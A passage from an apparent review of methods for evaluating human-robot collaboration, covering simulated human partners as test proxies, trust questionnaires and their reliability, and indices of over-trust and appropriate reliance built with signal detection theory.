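| Kang and colleagues | Diffusion Policy / BASS | Items delivered | 26% / 30% | 39% / 65% |
| | | Waiting for help (lower is better) | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.34 |

### Predicting which agent is better

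A developer choosing between two versions of a robot only needs tests with simulated partners to rank them correctly. Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can give an indication of that ranking. They point out that, with both simulated partners and people, Learn-Single made its partners faster and Plan-Pop3 took on more of the work.

The evidence on speed is weak. The simulated difference was only four points, and Learn-Single's result varied so much between partners that Puig and colleagues describe the two robots as similar. With people, the difference in steps just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The robots' order on share of work is better supported, because the confidence intervals from the human test don't overlap. But even a perfect match on two robots is weak evidence, since a random guess would get their order right half the time.

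The biggest difference in simulation was in task completion rate, and it disappeared with people. Learn-Single tended to go for one particular object. If its simulated partner went for the same one, the other object stayed where it was and the run failed. People saw what the robot was doing and took the other object. A developer would have picked Plan-Pop3 based on simulated completion rate but Learn-Single based on simulated speed, so the simulation could guide the choice only if the developer already knew which measure would predict results with people.

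In PARTNR, two planners took almost the same number of steps with a simulated person, but real people needed 19 per cent fewer steps with the fine-tuned model than with the other planner. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's speed. Presumably people carried on with the chores while the slower robot was still planning.

Agents' rankings with simulated partners matched their rankings with people most closely in Moving Out, where BASS performed best on all four measures with both. People also rated BASS as more helpful than the other agent. Many complained that the other agent held on to an item instead of handing it over.

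None of the three tests clearly shows people doing better with the agent that the proxies had ranked lower on the same measure. That is encouraging, but researchers tend to test only the agents that did well in simulation with people. An agent that does badly with every proxy but would work well with people never reaches the human study, so published comparisons can hardly ever reveal this kind of mistake. A better test would include agents from the top and bottom of the simulated ranking. *Cognitively Constrained Partners* describes a planned study in which 100 people will each play alone and with four types of agent. Four agents can be ranked in 24 orders, so a match between the simulated and human rankings would be much more convincing than it would be with two agents.

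### Predicting how well the agent will do

Simulated partners poorly predicted how often the robot would finish the job with a person, which anyone buying a household robot needs to know. Completion rates were higher with people in all three tests, by 13 to 49 percentage points. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapted to the robot's mistakes, while the language model playing the person could not recover from them.

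Measures other than the score got worse when people replaced the simulated partner, so the simulated score is not a reliable lower limit on how well an agent works with people. In PARTNR, the robot did about 60 per cent of the work with a simulated partner, but only 16 or 26 per cent with a person, depending on the planner. The teams with people also took more steps.

A developer also cannot apply a standard correction to the difference between two agents. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the gap between agents was smaller with people than with simulated partners, and in Habitat 3.0 the gap in completed tasks disappeared with people. In Moving Out, the gap grew from 4 points with simulated partners to 27 with people. This may be because a person can make up for a poor partner on some tasks, but cannot move a large item alone however well they adapt.

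Tests with simulated partners also correctly predicted whether a robot would help people in PARTNR, but not in Habitat 3.0. In PARTNR, a simulated person working with the robot took longer than a simulated agent working alone. Real people also took longer with a robot, needing at least 3,443 steps compared with 3,047 alone, while two people together needed 2,370. In Habitat 3.0, the simulated partners gained almost nothing from either robot, but people became considerably faster with both.

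### Keeping the proxies secret

Even a good proxy loses its value as a test once developers can train with it. To measure the advantage this gives, Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with the same clone they would use for the test. It generally outscored the agent trained with a clone made from other recordings. Developers in a public competition could gain the same advantage by accident if they repeatedly adjust their agents until the score goes up.

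*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by withholding the proxies. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on each other's hints. The players have no bodies, so the results don't cover collisions, reach or handovers, but a robotics laboratory could protect its proxies in the same way.

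The researchers first cloned human play from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. Clones often fail in unfamiliar positions, and in one test of three-player games they scored zero 71 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The quantity to minimise was

L = (1 − λ) · L(self-play) + λ · D(clone, proxy),

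where L(self-play) is the usual training loss, D measures how far the proxy's choice of moves departs from the clone's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that departure counts. After this step the three-player proxies scored zero in only 0.27 per cent of games. The two-player proxies still predicted a person's next move correctly 63 per cent of the time in games they had not trained on, and gave hints about as often as people do.

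Developers receive 3,079 of the human games for training, but the proxies stay on the organisers' server. Each team must register its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. On the first leaderboard, from 2025, the best two-player agent averaged 21.04 points out of 25 without using any human games. The best agent that did use them averaged 19.41.

Keeping the proxies secret stops developers from fitting their agents to them, but it doesn't make the proxies more like people. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work. The recorded games also all come from one website, whose players share a set of conventions. An earlier Hanabi study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), suggests that results with one group of players may not hold for another. Its AI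 agents tended to do well with non-experts, but human experts were clearly better partners for other experts. A robot that works well with a proxy of the laboratory's own engineers may likewise struggle with older people outside the laboratory.

### Adaptation, confusion and trust

Proxies leave out some of the human behaviour that matters most in a shared kitchen. The Hanabi proxies can respond to what their partner did earlier in a game, but unlike people, they don't get better at working with that partner over a week. An agent trained with a fixed clone also never learns to use a person's ability to adapt, as Carroll and colleagues note of their own agent.

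Simulated people are also rarely confused. In Habitat 3.0, the simulated person walks and picks things up using routines that have perfect information about the house. It never looks in the wrong cupboard, drops a cup or misreads why the robot has stopped. A developer could program such errors, but would first need studies of people to show how often they happen and what people do next.

Trust is harder still to simulate. A scripted partner can hand the robot every wine glass or none, but the programmer has decided how much it relies on the robot, so the test cannot show how much a person would. The scripted partner also has nothing to lose if a glass breaks. A language model can fill in a trust questionnaire, but its answers are evidence about people only if researchers have shown that people in the same situation give similar answers.

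For these reasons, some developers test agents with both simulated and human partners. The agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) play Overcooked with a simulated player cloned from human play and with real people, who also rate how fluent the coordination felt. Researchers can also ask human partners about trust, as *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) did with 119 people.

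## What can questionnaires show about trust in a robot?

To find out whether the woman trusts her kitchen robot, a researcher could use questions from published scales for measuring trust in machines, such as whether the robot is dependable, whether it is sincere, or whether its size intimidates her. She may find the first question easy and the second absurd, and she could answer the third without thinking about trust. Her score therefore depends partly on which scale the researcher chose.

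The table describes four of the main scales. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a scale for automated systems in general in 2000. Schaefer wrote the Trust Perception Scale-HRI for human-robot interaction, and Malle and Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration* (Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb, 2015) presents a scale for people who work next to factory robots.

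| Scale | Items | How people answer | What it takes trust to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Seven points, from "not at all" to "extremely" | One attitude, with suspicion at the opposite end |
| Schaefer | 40, or 14 in the short form | The percentage of the time the robot will behave in a certain way | Expectations about how the robot will perform, behave and communicate |
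| Malle and Ullman (first version) | 16 | 0 to 7, or "does not fit" | Expectations about performance and morality |
| Charalambous and colleagues | 10 | Five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | Feeling safe, relying on the robot and its gripper, and being at ease with its movement |

### Where the questions come from

Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their trust questionnaire from a list of words rather than from a theory of trust. They began with 176 words, cut them to 30 and grouped these by how closely people associated them, according to *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a review of trust questionnaires by Razin and Feigh (2023). The resulting questionnaire includes the statements that the system is reliable and that the person is wary of it.

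The grouping relied on just 30 students, and it differed between trust in people and trust in machines. Integrity was grouped with honour for people but stood alone for machines, perhaps because integrity in a machine means being sound rather than virtuous. The published scale uses the groups found for trust between people, although researchers give it to users of machines. Its designers also dropped emotionally neutral words such as "competence" and "predictability". Researchers still often use the scale to measure how capable people think a machine is, and the scores do correlate well with scales designed for that purpose.

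To develop the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, Schaefer started with 172 possible items and used experts' judgements to help choose among them. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable or follow directions. The long form also asks how often it will tell friend from foe and keep classified information secure, which makes little sense for a kitchen robot. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), Schaefer's 2016 paper doesn't define trust and identifies only 11 of the 14 items in the short form.

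Malle and Ullman do define trust, in a passage quoted in the HRI Scale Database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), as accepting vulnerability because one expects the other's future actions to show some mix of performance and morality. In *Trust*, Law and Scheutz (2019) similarly divide experiments into those on performance-based trust and those on relation-based trust. On Malle and Ullman's scale, people rate how well words such as "skilled" and "sincere" describe the robot. The woman might give her robot full marks for skill but suspect it of sending video of her kitchen to the manufacturer. A second version of the scale, with 20 items, adds benevolence.

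People may not think a word like "sincere" applies to a dishwashing arm, so the "does not fit" option matters. Without it, a middle rating could mean either "moderately sincere" or "this question makes no sense". In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) studied whether people think the items in trust questionnaires apply to different kinds of robots.

Charalambous and colleagues first interviewed 21 people at Cranfield University about what had affected their trust in two robot arms that had handed them steel pipes. All 21 mentioned the robots' motion, 20 mentioned reliability and 15 mentioned how complex the task was. The researchers turned the answers into 24 statements, tested these on 155 people who had worked with one of three industrial robots, and kept ten. The ten include one about feeling safe with the robot and one about knowing that the gripper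 would not drop the parts.

### Consistent answers can measure the wrong thing

Psychologists judge a scale by its reliability, which is how consistent its results are, and its validity, which is whether it measures what its users think it measures. The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which summarises how closely people's answers to the different items agree. In its standardised form,

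α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Razin and Feigh want an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also want it below 0.95, because a higher figure suggests that several items ask the same thing.

Alpha rises with the number of items even if the items agree no better, so comparing alphas can be misleading. At an average correlation of 0.3, four items give an alpha of 0.63, 12 give 0.84 and 40 give 0.94. In the factory scale, the two items on the robot's movement have an alpha of 0.612 and the four items on reliability have 0.712. By the formula, these alphas correspond to correlations of about 0.44 between the movement items and 0.38 between the reliability items, so the movement score has the lower alpha because it has fewer items.

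A high Cronbach's alpha is little evidence that a questionnaire measures trust. If the items asked whether the robot was charming, pleasant and likeable, the answers would agree closely, but the score would measure liking, and a person can like a robot without trusting it to carry glasses.

Answers can also agree because the statements are worded alike or because people tend to say yes to everything. Researchers include negative statements to guard against that tendency, but answers to negative statements tend to cluster together whatever the statements are about. Several studies have found that Jian's items split into a trust group and a distrust group. If distrust is a separate attitude, one total score hides the difference between a person who feels little of either and a person who feels a lot of both. Razin and Feigh warn that the split may come from the wording alone, and they regard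 the relation between trust and distrust as unsettled.

Testing a questionnaire's validity takes more work than calculating alpha. Its scores should agree with other measures of trust and be distinguishable from scores for liking. They should also drop when the experimenter makes the robot fail.

Selecting items for consistency can narrow what a scale measures. Charalambous and colleagues removed 11 of their 24 statements because they correlated too weakly with the rest, which raised alpha from 0.811 to 0.84, and dropped three more in a later analysis. These cuts removed all four statements about the complexity of the task, although most of the people they interviewed had said that complexity affected their trust. Leaving those statements out could be justified, since a difficult task may be a cause of low trust rather than a part of it, but alpha can't show which it is.

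### Which scales researchers use

Razin and Feigh found 62 different questionnaires in 173 experiments published up to June 2021. Jian's scale was the most common, used in about 22 per cent of the experiments. In about a third, the researchers developed their own questionnaire, often with items borrowed from existing ones. About one experiment in eight used a single question.

Many of these questionnaires had little evidence of reliability or validity. Razin and Feigh found no analysis of either for 24 per cent of the 62, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24 per cent. When researchers change a tested scale, the earlier evidence supports it less. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers Jian's scale, warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Researchers cannot rely on alpha to detect this problem, because it has stayed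 above 0.85 for Jian's scale in studies that kept very different numbers of items.

Razin and Feigh suggest a short scale by the psychologist Stephanie Merritt for quick questions during a task. For use before and after a task, when participants have more time, Razin and Feigh prefer a longer questionnaire by McKnight and colleagues, which measures several components of trust separately, or a shorter one by Körber. Anyone who writes a new scale should include at least three differently worded items and publish a factor analysis. Razin and Feigh recommend none of the four scales in the table. But the scales they do recommend are for technology in general, so a study of a robot arm may still need the factory scale's questions about being hurt.

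The HRI Scale Database ranks the scales by how many of its development guidelines they meet. The factory scale gets 85 per cent, the first version of Malle and Ullman's gets 62, Jian's 46 and Schaefer's 31. These ratings depend on what each paper reports. Malle and Ullman's second version gets only 23 per cent, partly because much of the information about its development is in Ullman's dissertation. The factory scale was tested only on university students and staff, so its high rating doesn't show that it works in factories.

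### Asking repeatedly

Trust can change within minutes, so some researchers give the same questionnaire several times. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people at a university worked with a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks in a store in the other. In each task, it succeeded once and showed a glad face, then failed by design, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

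People rated their trust at five points in the delivery task: before working with the robot, after its success, after its failure, after its apology and after a pause for thought. They gave four more ratings in the counting task. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Task | Before | Success | Failure | Apology | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
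| Counting bricks | – | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

Repeated ratings during the delivery task show that trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure and then recovered by 8.6 points, or 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered 38 per cent of the loss. If the researchers had asked only before and after the delivery task, they would have recorded 65.3 and 65.2 and concluded that trust had not changed.

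The overall score returned to its starting level, but the separate items also show that people's opinion of the robot had changed. When the robot failed at a delivery after its earlier success, its rating for meeting the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. After the apology, its ratings for friendliness and communication rose to the high 70s, above their starting level, while its competence ratings recovered only to the low 60s.

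The study cannot show that the apology caused the recovery in trust, because every participant received one and trust might have recovered without it. Testing this would require a second group whose robot failed and said nothing.

The questionnaire is an example of how scales change in use. Naderi and colleagues describe it as the validated 14-item form of Schaefer's scale, but it contains only six of the 11 short-form items that the HRI Scale Database identifies. It includes items on whether the robot is friendly, pleasant and supportive, and the item on acting responsibly appears twice. People also chose from five levels of agreement, each representing a range of percentages. The social ratings recovered best after the apology, so a version with fewer social items might have shown a smaller recovery. The size of that difference is hard to estimate because the paper doesn't make clear whether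 the overall score is an average of the items or the answer to a separate question.

Repeated questionnaires also interrupt the work being studied. The results for individual items cover seven moments, so each person gave at least 98 answers about the robot in a session of 90 to 120 minutes. Such interruptions are possible when the robot is holding a foam brick, but not when the task can't be paused, as with a boiling pan. The questions may also change the answers. Razin and Feigh point out that mentioning trust can make people suspicious, and a person who has just read an item about deception may watch the robot more warily.

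Giving people a questionnaire after the interaction avoids interrupting it, but Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* that such surveys miss changes in trust during the interaction and may not reflect how people behave.

One compromise is to ask a single question each time. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared a single question with Jian's scale and with Malle and Ullman's scale in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found that all three were equally sensitive to clear breaks in trust. Single questions are less suitable for measuring small or gradual changes, because the answers vary more from one time to the next. A single question also could not have shown that people found Naderi's robot friendlier but less competent.

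### Why a high score is not evidence of over-trust

In the three trials of the factory questionnaire, average scores on the original 24 statements ranged from 93.9 to 96.8 out of 120. People tended to trust the robots, but Charalambous and colleagues report no failure rates, so the scores cannot show whether the robots deserved that trust.

Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare with a robot's reliability because the units differ. No success rate corresponds to a score of 60 out of 84 on Jian's scale. Schaefer's long form gives a percentage, but it is an average over items that include friendliness, feedback and teamwork. If the woman's average is 80 per cent and her robot handles 80 per cent of wine glasses safely, the match is a coincidence. A researcher who wants to compare her trust with the robot's reliability has to ask her about the task the robot is tested on.

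A rising score is equally ambiguous. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology can do. They describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The drivers first read about it in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on Jian's scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Yet drivers tend to forget limitations they never meet on the road, and the steady scores did not show this. The drivers' trust may have been well calibrated for that route but too high for another.

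### What questionnaires can separate

Questionnaires are worth keeping mainly because the same behaviour can come from different beliefs. If the woman pulls her hand back when the arm moves, she may expect it to hit her or to drop the glass, or she may be giving it room. The factory scale has separate items for safety and grip, which could help distinguish the first two explanations. If she lets the robot wash up but shuts it in the kitchen at night, Malle and Ullman's scale could help show whether she doubts its abilities or its honesty.

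Questionnaires can also record expectations before there is any behaviour to observe. Naderi and colleagues took their first rating when people had only read a description of the robot. A researcher can ask the woman what she thinks her robot would do with a crystal decanter, without handing it one.

Critics point out that people don't always act on the trust they report. Razin and Feigh agree that trust alone does not predict whether people use a machine, because risk, need, coercion and stress also affect the decision. These other factors also make use alone an unreliable guide to trust.

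Part of the gap between ratings and decisions may come from thresholds. Razin and Feigh describe work on air-traffic control in which operators treated trust as a yes-or-no decision and trusted a system once their confidence passed a certain level. Most operators could say what that level was. Something similar may have happened with Naderi's robot. After the first task, 90 per cent of people said they would give it another chance, but only 63 per cent said so after the second, although average trust had fallen by just four points. A small drop in the average can take many people below their thresholds, and asking people is the most direct way to find their thresholds.

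Even researchers who want to replace questionnaires may have to ask people about trust first. Campagna and colleagues trained a program to estimate trust from the movements of a person and a robot arm. To get training examples, they repeatedly asked people which of two robot movements made them trust the robot more.

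## How is over-trust computed from ratings and choices?

Researchers have built indices of over-trust on three different comparisons, and one person can score well on one index and badly on another. Suppose a woman expects her robot to handle 95 of every 100 wine glasses without breaking them, and over a month she hands it 90 per cent of the glasses she uses. In a test, it handles 80 of 100 safely. The first kind of index compares her expectation with the robot's success rate, which gives a gap of 15 points. The second compares the share of glasses she hands over with the success rate, which gives a gap of 10 points. The third is based on whether she keeps back the glasses the robot would have broken, which neither gap shows.

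### Behaviour as a sign of trust

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of trust behaviours from the review by Kohn and colleagues. The list includes agreeing with the machine, delegating to it, intervening, checking its work, how quickly people respond and how much they stake on the result. Delegation is a strong sign of trust on this view because the person gives up a task they could have done themselves. The table lists five common measures and some factors besides trust that can affect them.

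| Behaviour | What researchers count | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Following | How often the person goes where the robot leads | Having no better plan, or having chosen the same route already |
| Accepting advice | How often the person switches to the robot's answer | Doubt about their own answer, or a wish to finish |
| Delegating | The share of the work the person gives the robot | Tiredness, a dull task, or curiosity about what the robot can do |
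| Intervening | How often the person stops or corrects the robot | Being answerable for the result, or enjoying control |
| Checking | How often the person inspects the robot's work | A rule that requires it, or having nothing else to do |

The link between ratings and behaviour is moderate at best. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which means their reports accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it.

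Benk and Sokol object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how often people agree with the AI. One reply is to stop treating this count as a measure of trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat reliance as behaviour that is separate from trust, and argue that trust scores don't show whether reliance is appropriate. This answers the objection for studies of reliance, but not for studies that infer over-trust from reliance.

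### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

The simplest index is a subtraction. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a system that monitors trust while a person uses an AI tool. At each step it calculates

gap = H − M,

where H is an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A tolerance band, τ, allows for small differences. The system records over-trust if the gap is above τ, under-trust if it is below −τ, and good calibration if it lies between the two. With a band of 0.08, an owner who expects 0.95 of a robot that achieves 0.80 over-trusts it.

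Ding and colleagues tried the system on a chatbot rather than a robot. Fifteen people worked through a total of 144 steps in hiring, financial or legal tasks. The estimate of trust depended mostly on whether the person accepted each answer, with about 15 per cent of the weight on their ratings. The estimate of trustworthiness came from an observer, who noted faults and improvements in the chatbot's answers. The system classified 55 steps as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated.

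These counts reflect the set-up more than the participants. All 15 sessions started in under-trust, before anyone had used the chatbot. M started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark, while H started at an average of 0.658, calculated from answers to a seven-point questionnaire. A participant would have needed to average more than 6 out of 7 to start inside the tolerance band. The questionnaire also included items on privacy concerns that the researchers did not reverse-score, so worrying more about privacy raised a participant's trust score.

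The choice of tolerance band matters just as much. Ding and colleagues used bands of 0.06 to 0.08, chosen in pilot tests. With a band of 0.02, 94 per cent of the steps would have counted as miscalibrated, compared with 49 per cent at 0.15 and 9 per cent at 0.30.

Timing can also produce a gap. In one session, the observer planted a fault, and M dropped to 0.492 before the participant had seen the faulty answer. H was still 0.876, so the system recorded a large over-trust gap. One step later, after the participant had read the answer, H fell to 0.650. A researcher who subtracts M from H needs to know whether the participant noticed the failure and carried on regardless or hadn't yet had a chance to notice it.

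### Putting trust and success on one scale

H and M, like questionnaire scores and success rates, may not be in the same units. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the comparison. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) criticize studies that match trust ratings to a system's reliability for the same reason.

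A researcher can compare trust with performance directly by asking people for a forecast, such as how many of the next ten glasses the robot will handle safely. The forecast and the test result are then both success rates. A forecast covers only trust in the robot's performance, which is the part of trust that a performance test can check.

Another way is to ask a yes-or-no question about a single result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a software agent for simulated tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. They said whether they trusted the agent's plan, and later its execution, to give a correct outcome. A person scored 1 for trusting a correct result or distrusting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Involving people in the planning and execution did not improve their calibration, possibly because the plans looked plausible even when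 they were wrong. The question would suit a robot equally well, since an owner can say whether she trusts it to put away a particular glass, and the researcher can see whether it succeeds.

Researchers can also change the system's reliability and check whether trust changes with it, without comparing the two levels directly. Mehrotra and colleagues describe experiments that did this, including one with systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. They also note that this method can miss trust that is badly matched to reliability. If a person rates a nearly perfect system low and a perfect one slightly higher, trust has moved in the right direction but is still far too low.

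### Why one gap is not enough

Lee and See defined resolution in words, but a researcher can estimate it as a slope:

resolution = change in trust ÷ change in capability.

Suppose one person works with three robots that succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time, but expects rates of 45, 50 and 55 per cent. The gaps are +25, 0 and −25 points, so the average gap is zero. But from the worst robot to the best, trust rises by only 10 points while capability rises by 60, which gives a slope of about 0.17. This person over-trusts the worst robot and under-trusts the best. A second person who expects 5, 35 and 65 per cent has a slope of 1 but is 15 points too pessimistic about every robot. General reassurance could correct the second person's expectations, but the first person needs to learn how much the robots differ in capability.

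Measuring specificity requires a separate gap for each function, because a single gap can hide that an owner overestimates her robot by 18 points with glasses. If she also underestimates it by 1 point with plates, the average absolute gap is 9.5 points. To measure temporal specificity, a researcher can change the robot's performance partway through and count how many trials pass before the person's forecasts match the new performance.

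Goroza and colleagues, at Tufts University, designed a game to compare trust, reliance and capability directly by measuring all three on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that 80 means twice as much as 40. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot called Otto, and use the keyboard to give Otto anything from none to all of the work. A practice round first adjusts the speed of the belt until the player can sort 80 per cent of the pieces alone. In the three rounds that follow, Otto sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, with the three rates in random order. The game pauses after every 20 pieces so that players can rate how much they trust Otto and how much they trust themselves.

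The paper describes a study planned with about 100 American participants and reports no results. It names a "Calibration Ratio" but gives no formula for it. An obvious candidate would be the share of work a player delegates divided by Otto's capability, with 1 as the ideal, but a player can achieve a ratio of 1 and still delegate poorly. Suppose a player can correctly sort up to 80 of every 100 pieces, and Otto correctly sorts half of the pieces it is given. If she gives Otto half the work, the ratio is 1, but the team sorts 50 + 25 = 75 pieces, fewer than the 80 she could sort alone. If she gives Otto only the 20 pieces she can't manage, the team sorts 80 + 10 = 90. Some studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed avoid this problem by calculating in advance the best amount to delegate and measuring how far people depart from it.

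### Ana and Ben

The indices so far measure how much a person trusts or relies on a robot, but not whether the person relies on it at the right moments. Suppose a robot is right in 70 of 100 cases, and two people, Ana and Ben, each follow it 70 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows when the robot is right (70 cases) | 49 | 65 |
| Follows when the robot is wrong (30 cases) | 21 | 5 |
| Over-reliance: share of wrong cases followed | 70% | 17% |
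| Under-reliance: share of right cases refused | 30% | 7% |
| Good decisions out of 100 | 58 | 90 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0 | 2.43 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.52 | −0.25 |

Ana and Ben each follow the robot exactly as often as it is right, so the gap between reliance and reliability is zero for both. But Ana follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, while Ben follows it mostly when it is right.

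The two error rates already show the difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, turns them into two more useful numbers. It assumes that a person forms an impression of how likely the robot is to be right each time, and follows if the impression is strong enough. These impressions form one bell curve for the cases in which the robot is right and another for those in which it is wrong. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and the criterion is where the person's threshold lies relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are

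d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where a hit means following the robot when it is right, a false alarm means following it when it is wrong, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Ana's two rates are both 0.70, so her d' is 0.524 − 0.524 = 0. Ben's are 0.929 and 0.167, so his d' is 1.465 − (−0.967), or about 2.43. A negative criterion means that a person is generally ready to follow, and a positive one that they are reluctant. Both Ana and Ben lean towards following.

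Researchers need to separate the two numbers when they test ways to improve reliance. If Ana followed the robot every time, she would make 70 good decisions instead of 58 without learning anything about when it fails. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations increased how often people relied on AI advice appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

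Sensitivity (d') is hard to estimate when the robot seldom fails. If someone never follows the robot when it is wrong, the false-alarm rate is 0 and its z-score is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, describes the usual correction, which replaces each rate with (count + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1). The corrected d' depends on the number of cases. A person who follows the robot in all 70 cases where it is right, and in none where it is wrong, gets a d' of 4.60 if there were 30 wrong cases but 3.61 if there were three. An experiment in which each person sees the robot fail once can't give a useful d' for any individual, though researchers can pool people's choices to describe the group.

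### Adding the stakes

Whether Ben follows the robot too readily depends on what a mistake costs him. If following a right robot brings a benefit and following a wrong one brings a cost, both compared with not following at all, then following pays only when

chance that the robot is right > cost ÷ (benefit + cost).

If the woman values a few minutes saved at the sink at 1 and counts a broken glass as a loss of 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. Her robot handles 80 per cent of glasses safely, so every ten glasses she hands over bring her, on average, eight gains of 1 and two losses of 9, a net loss of 10. She would be relying on the robot too much even if her trust was perfectly calibrated, so that she expected exactly 80 per cent. The robot handles 99 per cent of plates safely, which is well above the threshold if she values plates as much as glasses.

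Over-reliance in this sense means following the robot when the odds don't justify it, whether or not tonight's glasses survive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls this "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". Counting how often someone followed a wrong robot doesn't measure over-reliance, because a sensible decision can turn out badly.

Whether Ben's record shows over-trust depends on how much he loses by following the robot when it is wrong. If he loses as much as he gains by following it when it is right, he should follow whenever it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. On the assumptions of signal detection theory, the robot has about a 56 per cent chance of being right in the least promising cases he follows, so his criterion is close to the best he could choose and his five mistakes are no evidence of over-trust. If each mistake instead loses him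 9 points and each correct decision to follow gains him 1, he gains 65 points and loses 45. He still ends up 20 ahead, although the robot is right only 70 per cent of the time, because it is right in 93 per cent of the cases he picks. But he is now relying on it too much. If he were stricter and followed in only about 52 of the right cases and one of the wrong ones, he would score just over 40 points.

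Ana can't tell when the robot is right, so she can't do better by choosing when to follow it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should always rely on it if it does better than they would on average, and never if it does worse. At equal stakes, Ana should follow the robot every time, assuming she has nothing better to go on. At a cost of 9, she should never follow it. In both cases, these policies are better than following it 70 per cent of the time to match its 70 per cent accuracy. A gap of zero is therefore a poor target for how often people follow a robot, though it is a sensible one for what they expect of it.

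To apply the threshold, a researcher has to know what participants stood to lose. Mehrotra and colleagues found some element of risk in 78.3 per cent of the user studies they reviewed. Participants usually gained and lost points, or earned a bonus for doing well. Only one study used a task that was itself dangerous, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. Points make the threshold easy to calculate, but people may be more careful when they risk injury than when they risk losing points.

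### Whether the robot changed the person's mind

Ben followed the robot's advice on 65 questions where it was right, but he may have known many of those answers already. To check for this, researchers ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice and then let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each only be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes.

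| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Judged by the final choice | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
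| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the advice only confirms the first choice, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI. They use the other four to define two measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes in this form:

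relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance).

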